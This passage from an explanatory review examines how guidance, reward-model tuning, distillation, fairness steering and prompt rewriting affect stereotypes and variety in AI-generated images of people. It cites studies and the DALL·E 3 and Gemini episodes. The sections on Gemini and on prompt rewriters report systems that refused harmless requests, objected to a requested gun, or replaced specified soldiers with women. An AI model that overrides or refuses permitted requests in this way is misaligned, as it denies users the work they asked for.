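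Making a batch of images more varied in gender can make the poses more alike. d'Audiffret and colleagues show six generated faces, all women. When they steered the batch towards an even gender split, three of the women became men, but every face turned to the front and moved to the centre. Adding a separate diversity term restored some variety in the poses and faces.

In the larger test, with 10,000 images per attribute, the steering term produced nearly all of the shift toward the target demographic proportions. The discrepancy measures how far a set of images is from those proportions, with 0 as an exact match.

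| Attribute | No steering | Steering towards a target | With the diversity term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.257 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| Race | 0.606 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.666 | 0.183 | 0.184 |

The diversity term helped slightly with gender and race but not with eyeglasses. It helped more in a smaller face generator, reducing the gender discrepancy from 0.031 to 0.006. In these comparisons, the term was added to a sampler that already balanced the groups, so the results are weak evidence about diversity methods used alone. d'Audiffret and colleagues argue that such methods don't ensure fair representation, which is plausible because the methods don't specify any group or target share.

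Um and Ye's own method is designed to produce unlikely pictures rather than dissimilar ones. It adds a word to the prompt and adjusts that word's embedding during sampling to make the result less probable under the model. In their examples from SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of SDXL, some of the men are older and some of the women have darker skin than in ordinary samples. The examples are promising, but they don't show how often this happens. In the main experiments, the added word also started as "cool", which could affect who appears.

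An unlikely picture for an identity prompt could show an Indian teenager in jeans, or the usual old man in a turban against an unusual background. Counting turbans and recording ages and genders in a few hundred such pictures would distinguish the two.

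## What later training and steering change

Users can often change the guidance setting, but developers also change the model itself after it has learned from captions. Many tune it on human preferences, and some then train it to generate each image in fewer steps. Both kinds of training alter p(x|c), so any narrowing they cause remains even with guidance off. Researchers have also used further training and changes to the prompt's embedding to make the output more balanced.

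### Rewards for one picture at a time

Preference tuning starts with people comparing images made from the same prompt. A network called a reward model learns to predict their choices and gives any new image a score, r(x). The generator then trains to make images with higher scores. Widely used reward models include PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series.

Reward models score one image at a time, so nothing in the objective rewards variety across a set of images. A hundred near-identical portraits that each score 8 get the same total reward as a hundred varied ones that each score 8, and more than a varied hundred that average 7.9.

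Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original distribution p. Training then looks for the distribution q that maximises

E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p)

Here KL measures how far q is from p, and β is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities in q must sum to one, which a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each q(x) is zero:

r(x) − β[log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1] + λ = 0

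Solving for q gives

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation. The result is much older than image generators. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

Suppose that 40% of the images for a nationality prompt show a person in traditional dress in soft studio light, and the other 60% show a person in ordinary clothes on a street. If the studio portraits score 0.1 higher, tuning multiplies their odds by exp(0.1/β).

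| Penalty β | Studio portraits | Street pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1% |

On the scale that many reward models use, a gap of 0.1 between two images' scores means that people choose the higher-scoring one in 52.5% of comparisons. So a preference that most people would barely notice can determine almost every image.

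Without the penalty, only the best-scoring mode survives. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how the share sₖ of each mode changes during training:

dsₖ/dt = sₖ · (average reward of mode k − average reward overall)

The solution to this equation is the same exponential tilt, with training time in place of 1/β. Training longer therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty. This is idealised, since real training takes noisy steps and the modes themselves can change.

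The tilt looks like the guidance formula, but it favours images with high reward scores rather than distinctive ones. If the reward measures only how well an image matches its prompt, with r(x) = log p(c|x), the tilt is the same as idealised guidance at w = 1 + 1/β. Rewarding prompt match could therefore exaggerate a group's distinctive features. Most reward models also reward good looks, which would favour whatever the raters found attractive.

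### What the scorers prefer in people

Raters tend to prefer attractive faces even when the instructions mention only image quality. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Of the two real faces, participants tended to give the higher rank to the one they found more attractive, and the effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. They rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

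The same preference appears in reward models. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes of celebrity faces, one at a time, and compared the strength of each edit with the change in score. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation for four of the five preference models they tested, from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. For ImageReward it was 0.30. ImageReward's raters had instructions that stressed prompt match and fidelity over personal taste, which may explain the difference.

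Editing a face can also lower its score because the edit looks unnatural. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened or darkened the skin in 210 real photographs by fixed amounts. The LAION-Aesthetics scorer and PickScore both gave the unedited photographs close to the highest score, and scores fell with changes in either direction. LAION-Aesthetics scores fell about as much when the same lightness change was applied to everything except the skin. On generated faces, however, LAION-Aesthetics had seemed to give much higher scores to darker skin, so testing only those faces would have suggested a bias that almost disappears in real ones.

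A penalty that is equal in both directions doesn't explain the attractiveness result, because it produces no correlation with the direction of an edit. Mannering and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.35 between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores in unedited photographs.

Two studies found very different effects of reward models on skin colour and race. In Xu's real photographs, choosing the best of four versions with HPSv2 lightened the skin by only about a sixth of a step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and choosing with PickScore darkened it slightly. But in *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found very large changes when they used reward models to optimise images. They started with images of people from different groups, all for neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score, leaving the generator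 unchanged. Among images that a classifier had first labelled as non-white, 89.2% became white with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

One reason for the gap is that race involves hair and facial features as well as skin colour. Optimising the noise is also a much stronger intervention than choosing from four images. The starting images may have been fragile too, because the researchers had to search for noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman from a prompt that rarely gives one, and any disturbance might have returned such an image to the model's default. Fragility is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because in a control run that minimised the score instead, from the same starting points, the non-white groups mostly remained.

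Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of faces that differed mainly in race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even for words such as "dishonest". In occupation prompts, the scores tended to favour the gender that held more of those jobs in US labour statistics. Training a generator to maximise such scores would slightly reward occupational stereotypes.

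One of their tests did use prompts that named groups, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Optimising with PickScore increased how often a classifier flagged the images as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Optimising with a reward model can therefore add content the user didn't request when a prompt names a group, though this test didn't measure national costume or how similar the images were.

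Developers also use scorers to choose training pictures. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that the LAION-Aesthetics scorer had rated highly. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared captions of pictures scoring above and below a common cut-off of 6.5. Captions that mentioned women, Hindus or Christians appeared above it more often than chance would predict, and captions that mentioned men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. The highly rated set had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women" and only 20 with "lesbian" or "lesbians". A filter like this could also change how a group looks if a portrait in costume scores higher than a snapshot in an office, but the study counted words in captions and didn't examine clothing.

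### Variety before and after tuning

There is good evidence that preference tuning can reduce variety in images generally. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev in several ways and tested it on 3,200 prompts. Tuning with Flow-GRPO, with HPS as the only reward, cut the model's coverage of artistic styles from 0.179 to 0.044, where 1 would match a collection of real paintings. Variation in brightness, contrast and saturation also fell by more than half.

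The training algorithm affects how much variety a model loses. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO, a standard algorithm, with LOOP on prompts for a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah. PPO produced the least varied images for every animal, while one version of LOOP combined the highest reward with high variety.

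The results for people are more mixed. Chen and colleagues also made portraits from 800 prompts that combined an age, an ethnicity, a gender and a feature such as arched eyebrows. They used a face-recognition network to measure the average similarity between the faces.

| Tuning method | Face similarity, HPS reward | Face similarity, HPS and CLIP rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 0.280 | 0.280 |
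| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.252 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.276 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.306 |
| D²-Align (Chen and colleagues' own) | 0.251 | 0.237 |

With HPS alone, two of the methods made faces more alike. When the researchers added CLIP's score for prompt match, the same two methods produced faces at least as varied as the original model's, even though artistic styles still became less varied.

Faces within a named group could still look alike despite the lower similarity with CLIP, because the measure pools faces from different prompts. A reward for prompt match might even make faces within a group more alike by making the group more recognisable. Testing this would require many images from each prompt, with similarity measured separately for each prompt. The methods are also harder to compare because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps, while SRPO and the main stage of D²-Align trained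 for only 20.

Tuning can change who appears as well as how much they vary. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and tuned a small face generator with PickScore. In both models, the faces became younger and more often female. In the small generator, non-white faces also often became white. In a separate test with PixArt-α, the prompt asked for "an unattractive face", but noise optimisation with HPSv2.1 raised the faces' predicted attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

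For an identity prompt, this could replace one stereotype with another. If tuning made Midjourney's Indian portraits younger and more female, it would correct two of the skews that Rest of World found in 2023. But the portraits would be just as uniform if they all showed beautiful young women in saris instead of old men in turbans.

Liu and colleagues reward variety directly. They sort a prompt's images into clusters and give each image a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of its cluster. With 16 images, one from a cluster of 14 gets 1.07 and one from a cluster of two gets 2.83. When they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, a measure of visual difference was 0.152 with the bonus and 0.128 with ordinary tuning, and the quality scores were no lower. The prompts covered general subjects, and the bonus, like the samplers that push a batch apart, isn't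 specific to people.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a slower teacher. In step distillation, the student learns to do in one to eight steps what takes the teacher perhaps 50. In guidance distillation, it learns to produce the guided prediction in one pass instead of the usual two.

If a distilled model learns from a teacher that always uses a guidance strength of w = 5, its ordinary output already includes that guidance, and turning guidance off in the student doesn't remove it. Some distilled models, including FLUX.1-dev, take the guidance strength as an input, but they still only approximate the teacher's guided output at the strengths used in training. Testing how guidance affects stereotypes therefore requires an undistilled model.

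Step distillation can lose variety in another way. A one-step student that minimised its average error would produce blurry images, so developers use other objectives. Distribution matching distillation, for example, minimises KL(student‖teacher), which penalises a student only slightly for missing a rare mode. If the teacher makes 10% of its pictures in some mode and the student makes none, the penalty is only log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, whereas KL(teacher‖student) would be infinite.

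Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, found that distilled versions of SDXL produce less varied images than the original. They recovered the variety without retraining by using the original model for the first step and the distilled one for the rest. This combination was nearly as fast as the distilled model alone, and its images were slightly more varied than the original's. Controls they trained on the original model, such as a slider for a person's age, also worked in the distilled one. Distillation therefore seems to leave the model's concepts intact and to reduce variety mainly at the start of sampling.

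Liu and colleagues similarly found that when images shared the early part of their sampling path, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. Neither result is specific to images of people. If the original model draws nearly every Indian person in a turban, the student model would learn to do the same, and using the original's first step would restore only the variety the original had.

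### Autoregressive generators

An autoregressive model can use guidance too. At each position it calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible token, once with the prompt and once without:

ℓ̂ = ℓ(∅) + w[ℓ(c) − ℓ(∅)]

Turning these logits into probabilities gives each token a weight of p(token|c)^w · p(token|∅)^(1−w), given the tokens so far. This is the idealised guidance formula, and here it holds exactly for each token. If a single token determined a person's hair colour, guidance would increase red hair as much as in the earlier example. But hair colour depends on many tokens, and the model rescales its probabilities after each one, so the finished pictures don't follow the formula exactly.

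Two other settings affect variety. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely without comparing their probabilities to those for the empty prompt, so it favours common features over distinctive ones. Choosing only from the few most likely tokens also removes rare ones. An autoregressive model could therefore draw too many redheads or too few, depending on how its developer combined these settings.

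There is much less evidence on variety for autoregressive models than for diffusion models. In *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found the familiar trade-off in LlamaGen, an open model: with stronger guidance, individual images were more realistic, but together they covered less of the variety in real photographs. They tested categories such as animals and objects. Outsiders can't repeat the test on ChatGPT's image generator because OpenAI offers no guidance setting. The high stereotype scores that Dai and colleagues reported for GPT Image 2 could come from its data, tuning or sampling.

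### Correcting the balance on purpose

Fairness fine-tuning avoids the main weakness of ordinary preference tuning by training on batches. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen et al., 2024) describes a method that generates a batch of faces and uses a classifier to estimate each person's gender and race. It then assigns each image a target group so that the batch matches a chosen distribution with as little change as possible. The generator trains towards those targets, while other terms in the loss keep the rest of the image similar. This greatly reduced gender and racial skew for occupation prompts. The target needn't be equal shares; the researchers also trained a model to show 75% young and 25% older people.

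Distribution guidance does something similar without retraining the generator. In *Balancing Act* (2024), Parihar and colleagues train a small network that uses the generator's internal features to predict the mix of attributes in a batch. During sampling, they use its predictions to steer the whole batch towards the desired mix.

Embedding steering changes the embedding, the numbers that represent the prompt. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, add a small adjustment to the embedding and revise it during sampling. At selected steps, the program estimates the finished image and uses CLIP to compare it with texts such as "a male person" and "a female person". The adjustment then moves the image towards the text assigned as its target. In a test of six neutral occupation prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a measure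 of gender imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.26, where 0 is balanced.

A corrected model may stay balanced only under the settings its developers used. In the StayFair test, a fairness-tuned model became less balanced when the guidance scale changed.

### Balanced totals and uniform groups

A method can balance demographic groups across a set of images while making the people within each image more alike. For example, if 100 pictures show four nurses each, and all four are Asian in 25 pictures, Black in 25, Indian in 25 and white in 25, each group makes up a quarter of the faces, but no picture shows a mixed team.

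Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found nearly this result with an existing method called Embedding Arithmetic. The method averages the difference between the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of an Asian nurse" and "a photo of a nurse", then adds that average to the prompt's embedding. This shifts the whole picture, so everyone in it moves towards the same group.

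Their own method, Spatially Gated Steering, treats each person separately. It lets sampling run for a few steps, finds the people from the model's attention patterns and assigns each one a random gender and race. For the next few steps it makes one additional prediction per person and applies it only to that person's region Mᵢ:

v̂ = v_base + λ Σᵢ (vᵢ − v_base) · Mᵢ

Here v_base is the ordinary prediction, vᵢ is the prediction with the embedding shifted towards person i's assigned group, and λ is the strength. The table covers 4,500 images per method and model, made from neutral prompts about 30 occupations. Variety within an image is an entropy score that combines race and gender, from 0 (everyone in the same group) to 1 (as mixed as possible). The other columns show the paper's imbalance scores, converted to percentage points.

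| Model and method | Variety within an image | Largest gap from a 25% share, by race | Gap from a 50% share, by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unsteered | 0.52 | 56 | 30 |
| Embedding Arithmetic | 0.29 | 6 | 22 |
| Spatially Gated Steering | 0.79 | 22 | 25 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, unsteered | 0.55 | 46 | 18 |
| Embedding Arithmetic | 0.32 | 5 | 15 |
| Spatially Gated Steering | 0.83 | 23 | 12 |

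Embedding Arithmetic almost balanced the racial totals in both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, but it made the people within each image much more alike than they were without steering. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 result is more convincing because its CLIP score, which measures how well images match the prompt, hardly changed. In FLUX, the score fell from 0.321 to 0.236, so the steering may have damaged the images in other ways too.

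Spatially Gated Steering produced the most mixed groups of people within an image, but its racial totals were less balanced, and it did little to improve gender diversity in FLUX. The variety within each image was nearly guaranteed because the method assigns demographic groups at random. In a separate study, 65 people compared pairs of images, and 88.5% of their judgements favoured the method over unsteered FLUX for diversity. Overall preference was split about evenly between the two.

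*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a different approach called DisCo, which penalizes a generator during training for producing similar faces in the same image. This should prevent five copies of one person, but it would not penalize an image of five white men with different faces.

### Whether balancing reduces caricature

There seems to be no direct evidence that balancing gender or race in neutral prompts makes images from identity prompts less caricatured. The main tests of the corrections above measure who appears for prompts such as "a nurse" or "a CEO", not how a group looks when the prompt names it.

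Balancing might help if it also made the empty-prompt images more varied. Guidance exaggerates features that are rare in those images, so it would exaggerate them less if they were more common there. In the red-hair example, doubling the share of redheads among all images from 1% to 2% would lower their share for "an Irish person" at w = 2 from 55% to 38%. Balancing may help less with costume, because adding Indian people in ordinary clothes to the empty-prompt images wouldn't make turbans any less distinctive.

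Other parts of these methods could make caricature worse. Several use a classifier or CLIP to decide whether an image shows the intended group, and a clichéd image may be the easiest to classify. Spatially Gated Steering also takes the difference between the model's prediction for a group and its neutral prediction, and multiplies it by λ, which is 4 in the main FLUX tests. This is the same operation as guidance, with the original prompt in place of the empty one, so it could exaggerate whatever distinguishes the group. People mostly keep their work clothes in the paper's examples, but the researchers didn't measure stereotyped features. The method also ignores any demographics the prompt specifies. The researchers warn that it would change the people in "four male doctors", and it would presumably do the same to "four Nigerian doctors".

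The most relevant positive result is still AlDahoul and colleagues' further training on varied portraits, which changed how people within a group looked. That is different from changing how often the group appears. To test whether balancing how often groups appear is enough to change how their members look, researchers could give "an Indian person" to a fairness-tuned model and to its original, with the same starting noise, and compare clothing, age, gender and facial similarity.

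## What prompt rewriters add

A prompt rewriter changes the prompt itself, unlike fairness tuning and steering, which change how the generator responds to it. If a user types "an Indian person" and the rewriter turns it into a paragraph about an old man in a turban at a market, the generator will probably draw that man, even if it would have produced varied pictures from the original prompt. A rewriter can also make the results more varied by asking for a nurse in one picture and a student in the next.

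### Variation between rewrites and within one rewrite

Suppose a generator shows a traditional garment in 30% of its pictures for some nationality, and a rewriter names the garment in 80% of its rewrites. The generator draws the garment 95% of the time when the text names it and 30% of the time otherwise. The garment's new share is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

The share has risen from 30% to 82% without any change to the generator.

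Rewriting also changes where the variety in a set of images comes from. The variance formula used earlier for groups also applies to rewrites. The total variance is the average variance among images made from the same rewrite, plus the variance between the averages of different rewrites. In the table, a picture scores 1 if it shows the garment and 0 if it doesn't, so the total can be at most 0.25. The last row assumes that the generator draws the garment 5% of the time when the text names other clothes.

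| Rewriter | Share with the garment | Variation within a rewrite | Variation between rewrites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Names the garment in 80% of rewrites | 82% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always names the garment | 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Names the garment in half and other clothes in half | 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In the last row, each rewrite nearly determines the clothing, but the whole set is as varied as possible because the rewrites differ. Detailed text leaves the generator less to vary, so when a rewriter adds detail, most of the variety has to come from differences between its rewrites.

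It can't do that if the service makes the whole batch from one rewritten prompt. With the 80% rewriter, all four pictures in a batch would show the garment 65% of the time if they shared a rewrite and 45% of the time if each had its own, compared with under 1% without any rewriting.

### Why language models choose stock details

A rewriter often has to describe a person from a named group in visual detail. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly the same task, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself," and collected 2,700 descriptions covering 15 combinations of race and gender.

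In one description, GPT-4 gave a nonbinary Middle Eastern person eyeliner in the style of Egyptian royalty, hair that moved like desert sand, and colourful draped fabrics. In another, it gave a white man light blue eyes and pale skin that sometimes reddened in the sun. An image generator following the first description would have to draw something like a costume, but it could dress the white man in anything.

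To find each group's characteristic words, the researchers compared the models' descriptions of it with those of white people, men, or both, depending on the group. This comparison will find distinctive words for any group, so they also tested whether the models' descriptions were more stereotyped than ones people had written in response to the same prompt. The models' descriptions contained more words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans.

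The models used only the stereotype words that sound positive, such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range, so a filter that looks for insults would miss these stereotypes. But the word lists are a crude measure. GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its descriptions of Black people did. Both models are also several generations old.

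Language models may also make members of a group seem too similar. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) tested four models in studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and concluded that models can misportray groups and "flatten" them. It studied language models as substitutes for survey respondents, so the result doesn't directly measure how they describe clothes or settings.

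Preference tuning may add to the problem through typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this bias as a cause of low variety that lies in the preference data, and not only in the training algorithm. Suppose raters' liking for familiar text adds α · log p(x) to the reward, where p(x) is the text's probability before tuning. The exponential tilt from preference tuning then gives

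q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + α/β)

where β is again the penalty for moving away from the original model. If a model can place a person in a village market (60%) or an office (40%), an exponent of 3 raises the market to 77%, and an exponent of 5 raises it to 88%. Like plain sharpening in image sampling, this favours the most common description, which may already be a cliché.

One remedy is to ask the model for several descriptions in a single response. Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, does this and also has the model give the probability of each answer, though the probabilities may not matter much. In a test with simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when it simply listed up to 100 of them, and 87% with a version of Verbalized Sampling. With a small Llama model, Verbalized Sampling was ahead by about one point. A rewriter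 could likewise write four prompts together, so that each one can differ from the others.

### Instructions inside the text encoder

When a language model serves as the text encoder, its system prompt can also affect the picture by influencing the embedding, even if the model writes no new prompt. Park and colleagues published the default system prompts of four open systems. SANA 1.5's contains an instruction to produce an "Enhanced prompt" and includes an example in which "A cat sleeping" becomes a small white cat on a sunny windowsill. Qwen-Image's contains an instruction to give details such as colour, shape and texture. None of the four contains an instruction to choose a person's gender or ethnicity, but a model that fills in missing details may fill in those too.

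The researchers built a benchmark, CompBias, to test this. It has 1,024 prompts, made from 256 occupations at four levels of detail:

- the occupation alone, such as "a botanist"
- the occupation with one demographic attribute, such as "an Asian botanist"
- the same with an activity, such as listening to music
- a long description that a language model wrote from the occupation alone.

The researchers made ten images per prompt with each of eight generators. Four generators used older text encoders (CLIP and T5), and four used language models. A vision-language model labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people shown, leaving out any attribute the prompt specified. The bias score runs from 0, when the labels are spread evenly across categories, to 1, when they all fall into one.

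On average, the systems with language models had higher scores at every level of detail. They also followed the prompts more closely. Park and colleagues repeated parts of the test on six of the eight systems, using other judges and age categories.

| System | Encoder | InternVL3 as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Different age categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Older | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.667 |
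| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Older | 0.806 | 0.748 | 0.699 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Older | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Older | 0.842 | 0.886 | 0.679 |
| SANA 1.5 | Language model | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.685 |
| Qwen-Image | Language model | 0.867 | 0.897 | 0.728 |

Qwen-Image has the highest score in every column, but SANA's rank depends on the method. FLUX.1 Kontext outscores SANA when GPT-4o is the judge, and two systems with older encoders outscore it when the age categories change. The two families also differ in training data, size and later tuning, so even a consistent gap wouldn't prove that the encoder caused it. A better test would train the same generator twice, once with each kind of encoder.

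Naming an attribute other than ethnicity in the prompt, such as gender or age, mainly narrowed the range of ethnicities in the images. With InternVL3 as judge, the ethnicity score rose from 0.773 to 0.881 in SANA and from 0.725 to 0.828 in Qwen-Image. The scores for age and appearance fell slightly.

The benchmark's long descriptions come closest to explicit prompt rewriting. The language model often added personal characteristics to them without being asked. "A credit analyst" became a young woman in her late twenties, and "an agricultural scientist" became a middle-aged man with a neat beard. Qwen-Image's ethnicity score was 0.939 with the long descriptions and 0.725 with the occupation alone.

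All ten images for a long description came from the same rewrite, so this test measures only the variation within one rewrite. Another rewrite of "a credit analyst" might have described an older man. To measure the full effect of rewriting "an Indian person", a researcher could collect 50 rewrites, make ten images from each, and compare those 500 images with 500 made from the original prompt.

### What the system prompt changes

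Park and colleagues also ran the systems without their system prompts. In the text embeddings, occupations became less strongly associated with one gender. When the researchers had a language model turn its representation back into words, far fewer of those words were gendered.

The finished images changed much less. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA. The average CLIP similarity between images fell from 0.911 to 0.908 in Qwen-Image and from 0.874 to 0.857 in SANA. Most of the skew in these two systems remains without a system prompt, so the prompt seems to explain only a small part of it.

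The demographics in the decoded text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. Park and colleagues treat this as evidence that associations pass from the text to the image, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two would match by chance. If men appeared in 80% of the texts and 80% of the pictures, with no connection between the two, the genders would match 68% of the time. The decoded text is also only a probe, since the generators don't read it.

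Changing the system prompt had a larger effect than removing it. The researchers' method, FairPro, asks the language model to consider which stereotypes a user's prompt might trigger, then write a new system prompt for that request. It should leave anything the user specified unchanged. This takes one extra call to the language model, which adds about 5% to Qwen-Image's running time and 23% to SANA's.

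FairPro reduced the average bias score to 0.844 in Qwen-Image and 0.790 in SANA. The reduction came mostly from gender and ethnicity, while age bias barely changed. SANA's images also became more varied, especially for short prompts.

| Level of detail | SANA, CLIP similarity by default | With FairPro |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.871 | 0.744 |
| With an attribute | 0.880 | 0.784 |
| With an attribute and activity | 0.877 | 0.809 |
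| Long description | 0.867 | 0.825 |

The improvement depended on tailoring the instructions to the request. A fixed fairness instruction slightly raised the bias score for plain occupations in both systems, from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA. Rewriting the user's prompt while keeping the default system prompt did little. For example, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't specify who the doctor is.

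Even with FairPro, the scores remain much closer to 1 than to 0, and they measure skew, not caricature.

### DALL·E 3 and Gemini

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that GPT-4 turned users' requests into more detailed prompts. Because the people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions so that its prompts would describe a wider range of people.

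According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, a leaked version of the instructions asked for four captions "as diverse as possible" by default. OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the text was genuine. If it was, much of the variety in DALL·E 3's images came from differences between the rewritten prompts.

OpenAI scored how well the prompts matched its guidelines, and the tuned instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Passing the prompts through a second language model raised it to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without that step to limit delay and complexity. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

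The system card also documents side effects. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the background as well as the man. In an early version, the rewriter applied a rule about people to a request about tiny potato kings, which didn't need any people, and added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens.

Google's Gemini had a more public failure in February 2024, when it produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Gemini's historical images often downplayed or left out white people. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), written by a Google executive, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't accounted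 for prompts that clearly shouldn't show a range. The feature had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

This episode is good evidence that a general rule about diversity can override context, but weaker evidence about which component did so. Raghavan mentions only "tuning", which could mean changes to the image model, the instructions around it, or both, although people sometimes cite the episode as a failure of prompt rewriting.

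### Rewriting for a wider range of people

When a prompt leaves a person's demographics open, rewriting it can greatly change who appears in the images. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral each write four new versions of 41 prompts. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of occupations, the share of people who weren't white rose from 25.4% to between 47.5% and 56.9%, depending on the language model.

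Without rewriting, 12 of the 14 occupations had only men or only women in all four images. With Claude's prompts, every occupation had at least one image of its underrepresented gender, but with Llama's, seven occupations still had none. Claude and ChatGPT more often described visible characteristics, whereas Llama and Mistral tended to add the word "diverse", which doesn't help much when the picture shows one person. All the language models also missed some stereotypes. For example, "an emotional person" produces mostly women, but their rewrites varied age and ethnicity more than gender.

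Rewriting prompts about places had mixed results. Pictures of African houses became much more varied, but ChatGPT's rewrites for an Ethiopian car replaced one cliché with another by producing cars in the colours of the Ethiopian flag, and some of Claude's rewrites for cars removed every recognisable sign of the country.

Prompt rewriting can also override detailed instructions. One language model returned an objection to the gun in a request for a soldier with a gun, and Mistral changed all the soldiers to women. Several models changed a request for one person into a request for a diverse group. Peinl suggests instructing the rewriter to leave prompts alone when they are already specific.

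### Replacing one stereotype of a nationality with another

The most relevant test of rewriting identity prompts is *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 34 nationalities from Jha and colleagues' audit and made four images of each with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI's Core model. GPT-4o answered 12 questions about each image, such as whether the clothing reinforced a negative stereotype. The share of "yes" answers is the Social Stereotype Index.

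GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes. The average index fell from 0.36 to 0.14, or from about four of the 12 stereotypes to fewer than two. All three generators improved, and stereotyped clothing, lifestyles and objects became much less common.

This index measures negative stereotypes, not how much the pictures vary. For example, the rewriter changed "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" to specify someone confident and smartly dressed in a city, to reflect "the diversity and modernity of contemporary Bangladesh". The pictures then showed cityscapes, offices and social events instead of rural scenes and markets. A hundred pictures of the same confident professional could score 0 on the index.

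GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and judged the results, so it may have missed clichés it had introduced. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with about 87% of its answers for nationalities. This supports its answers to the questions on the list, but the check didn't cover stereotypes outside the list.

Barve and colleagues acknowledge that the new images lost some cultural detail and often showed groups instead of one person. Rewriting also didn't remove some stereotypes from images of occupations. The images still showed musicians as Black men with guitars, now at a public concert, and all the dietitians were still women.

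In interviews with 17 people, participants wanted diversity but often found familiar stereotypes closer to what they expected. One participant would have accepted a picture of a Bangladeshi person with a beard and traditional clothes, but was disappointed to see no men among the pictures of "a beautiful person". A service that learned only from users' immediate choices could therefore bring the stereotypes back.

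### Overcorrection

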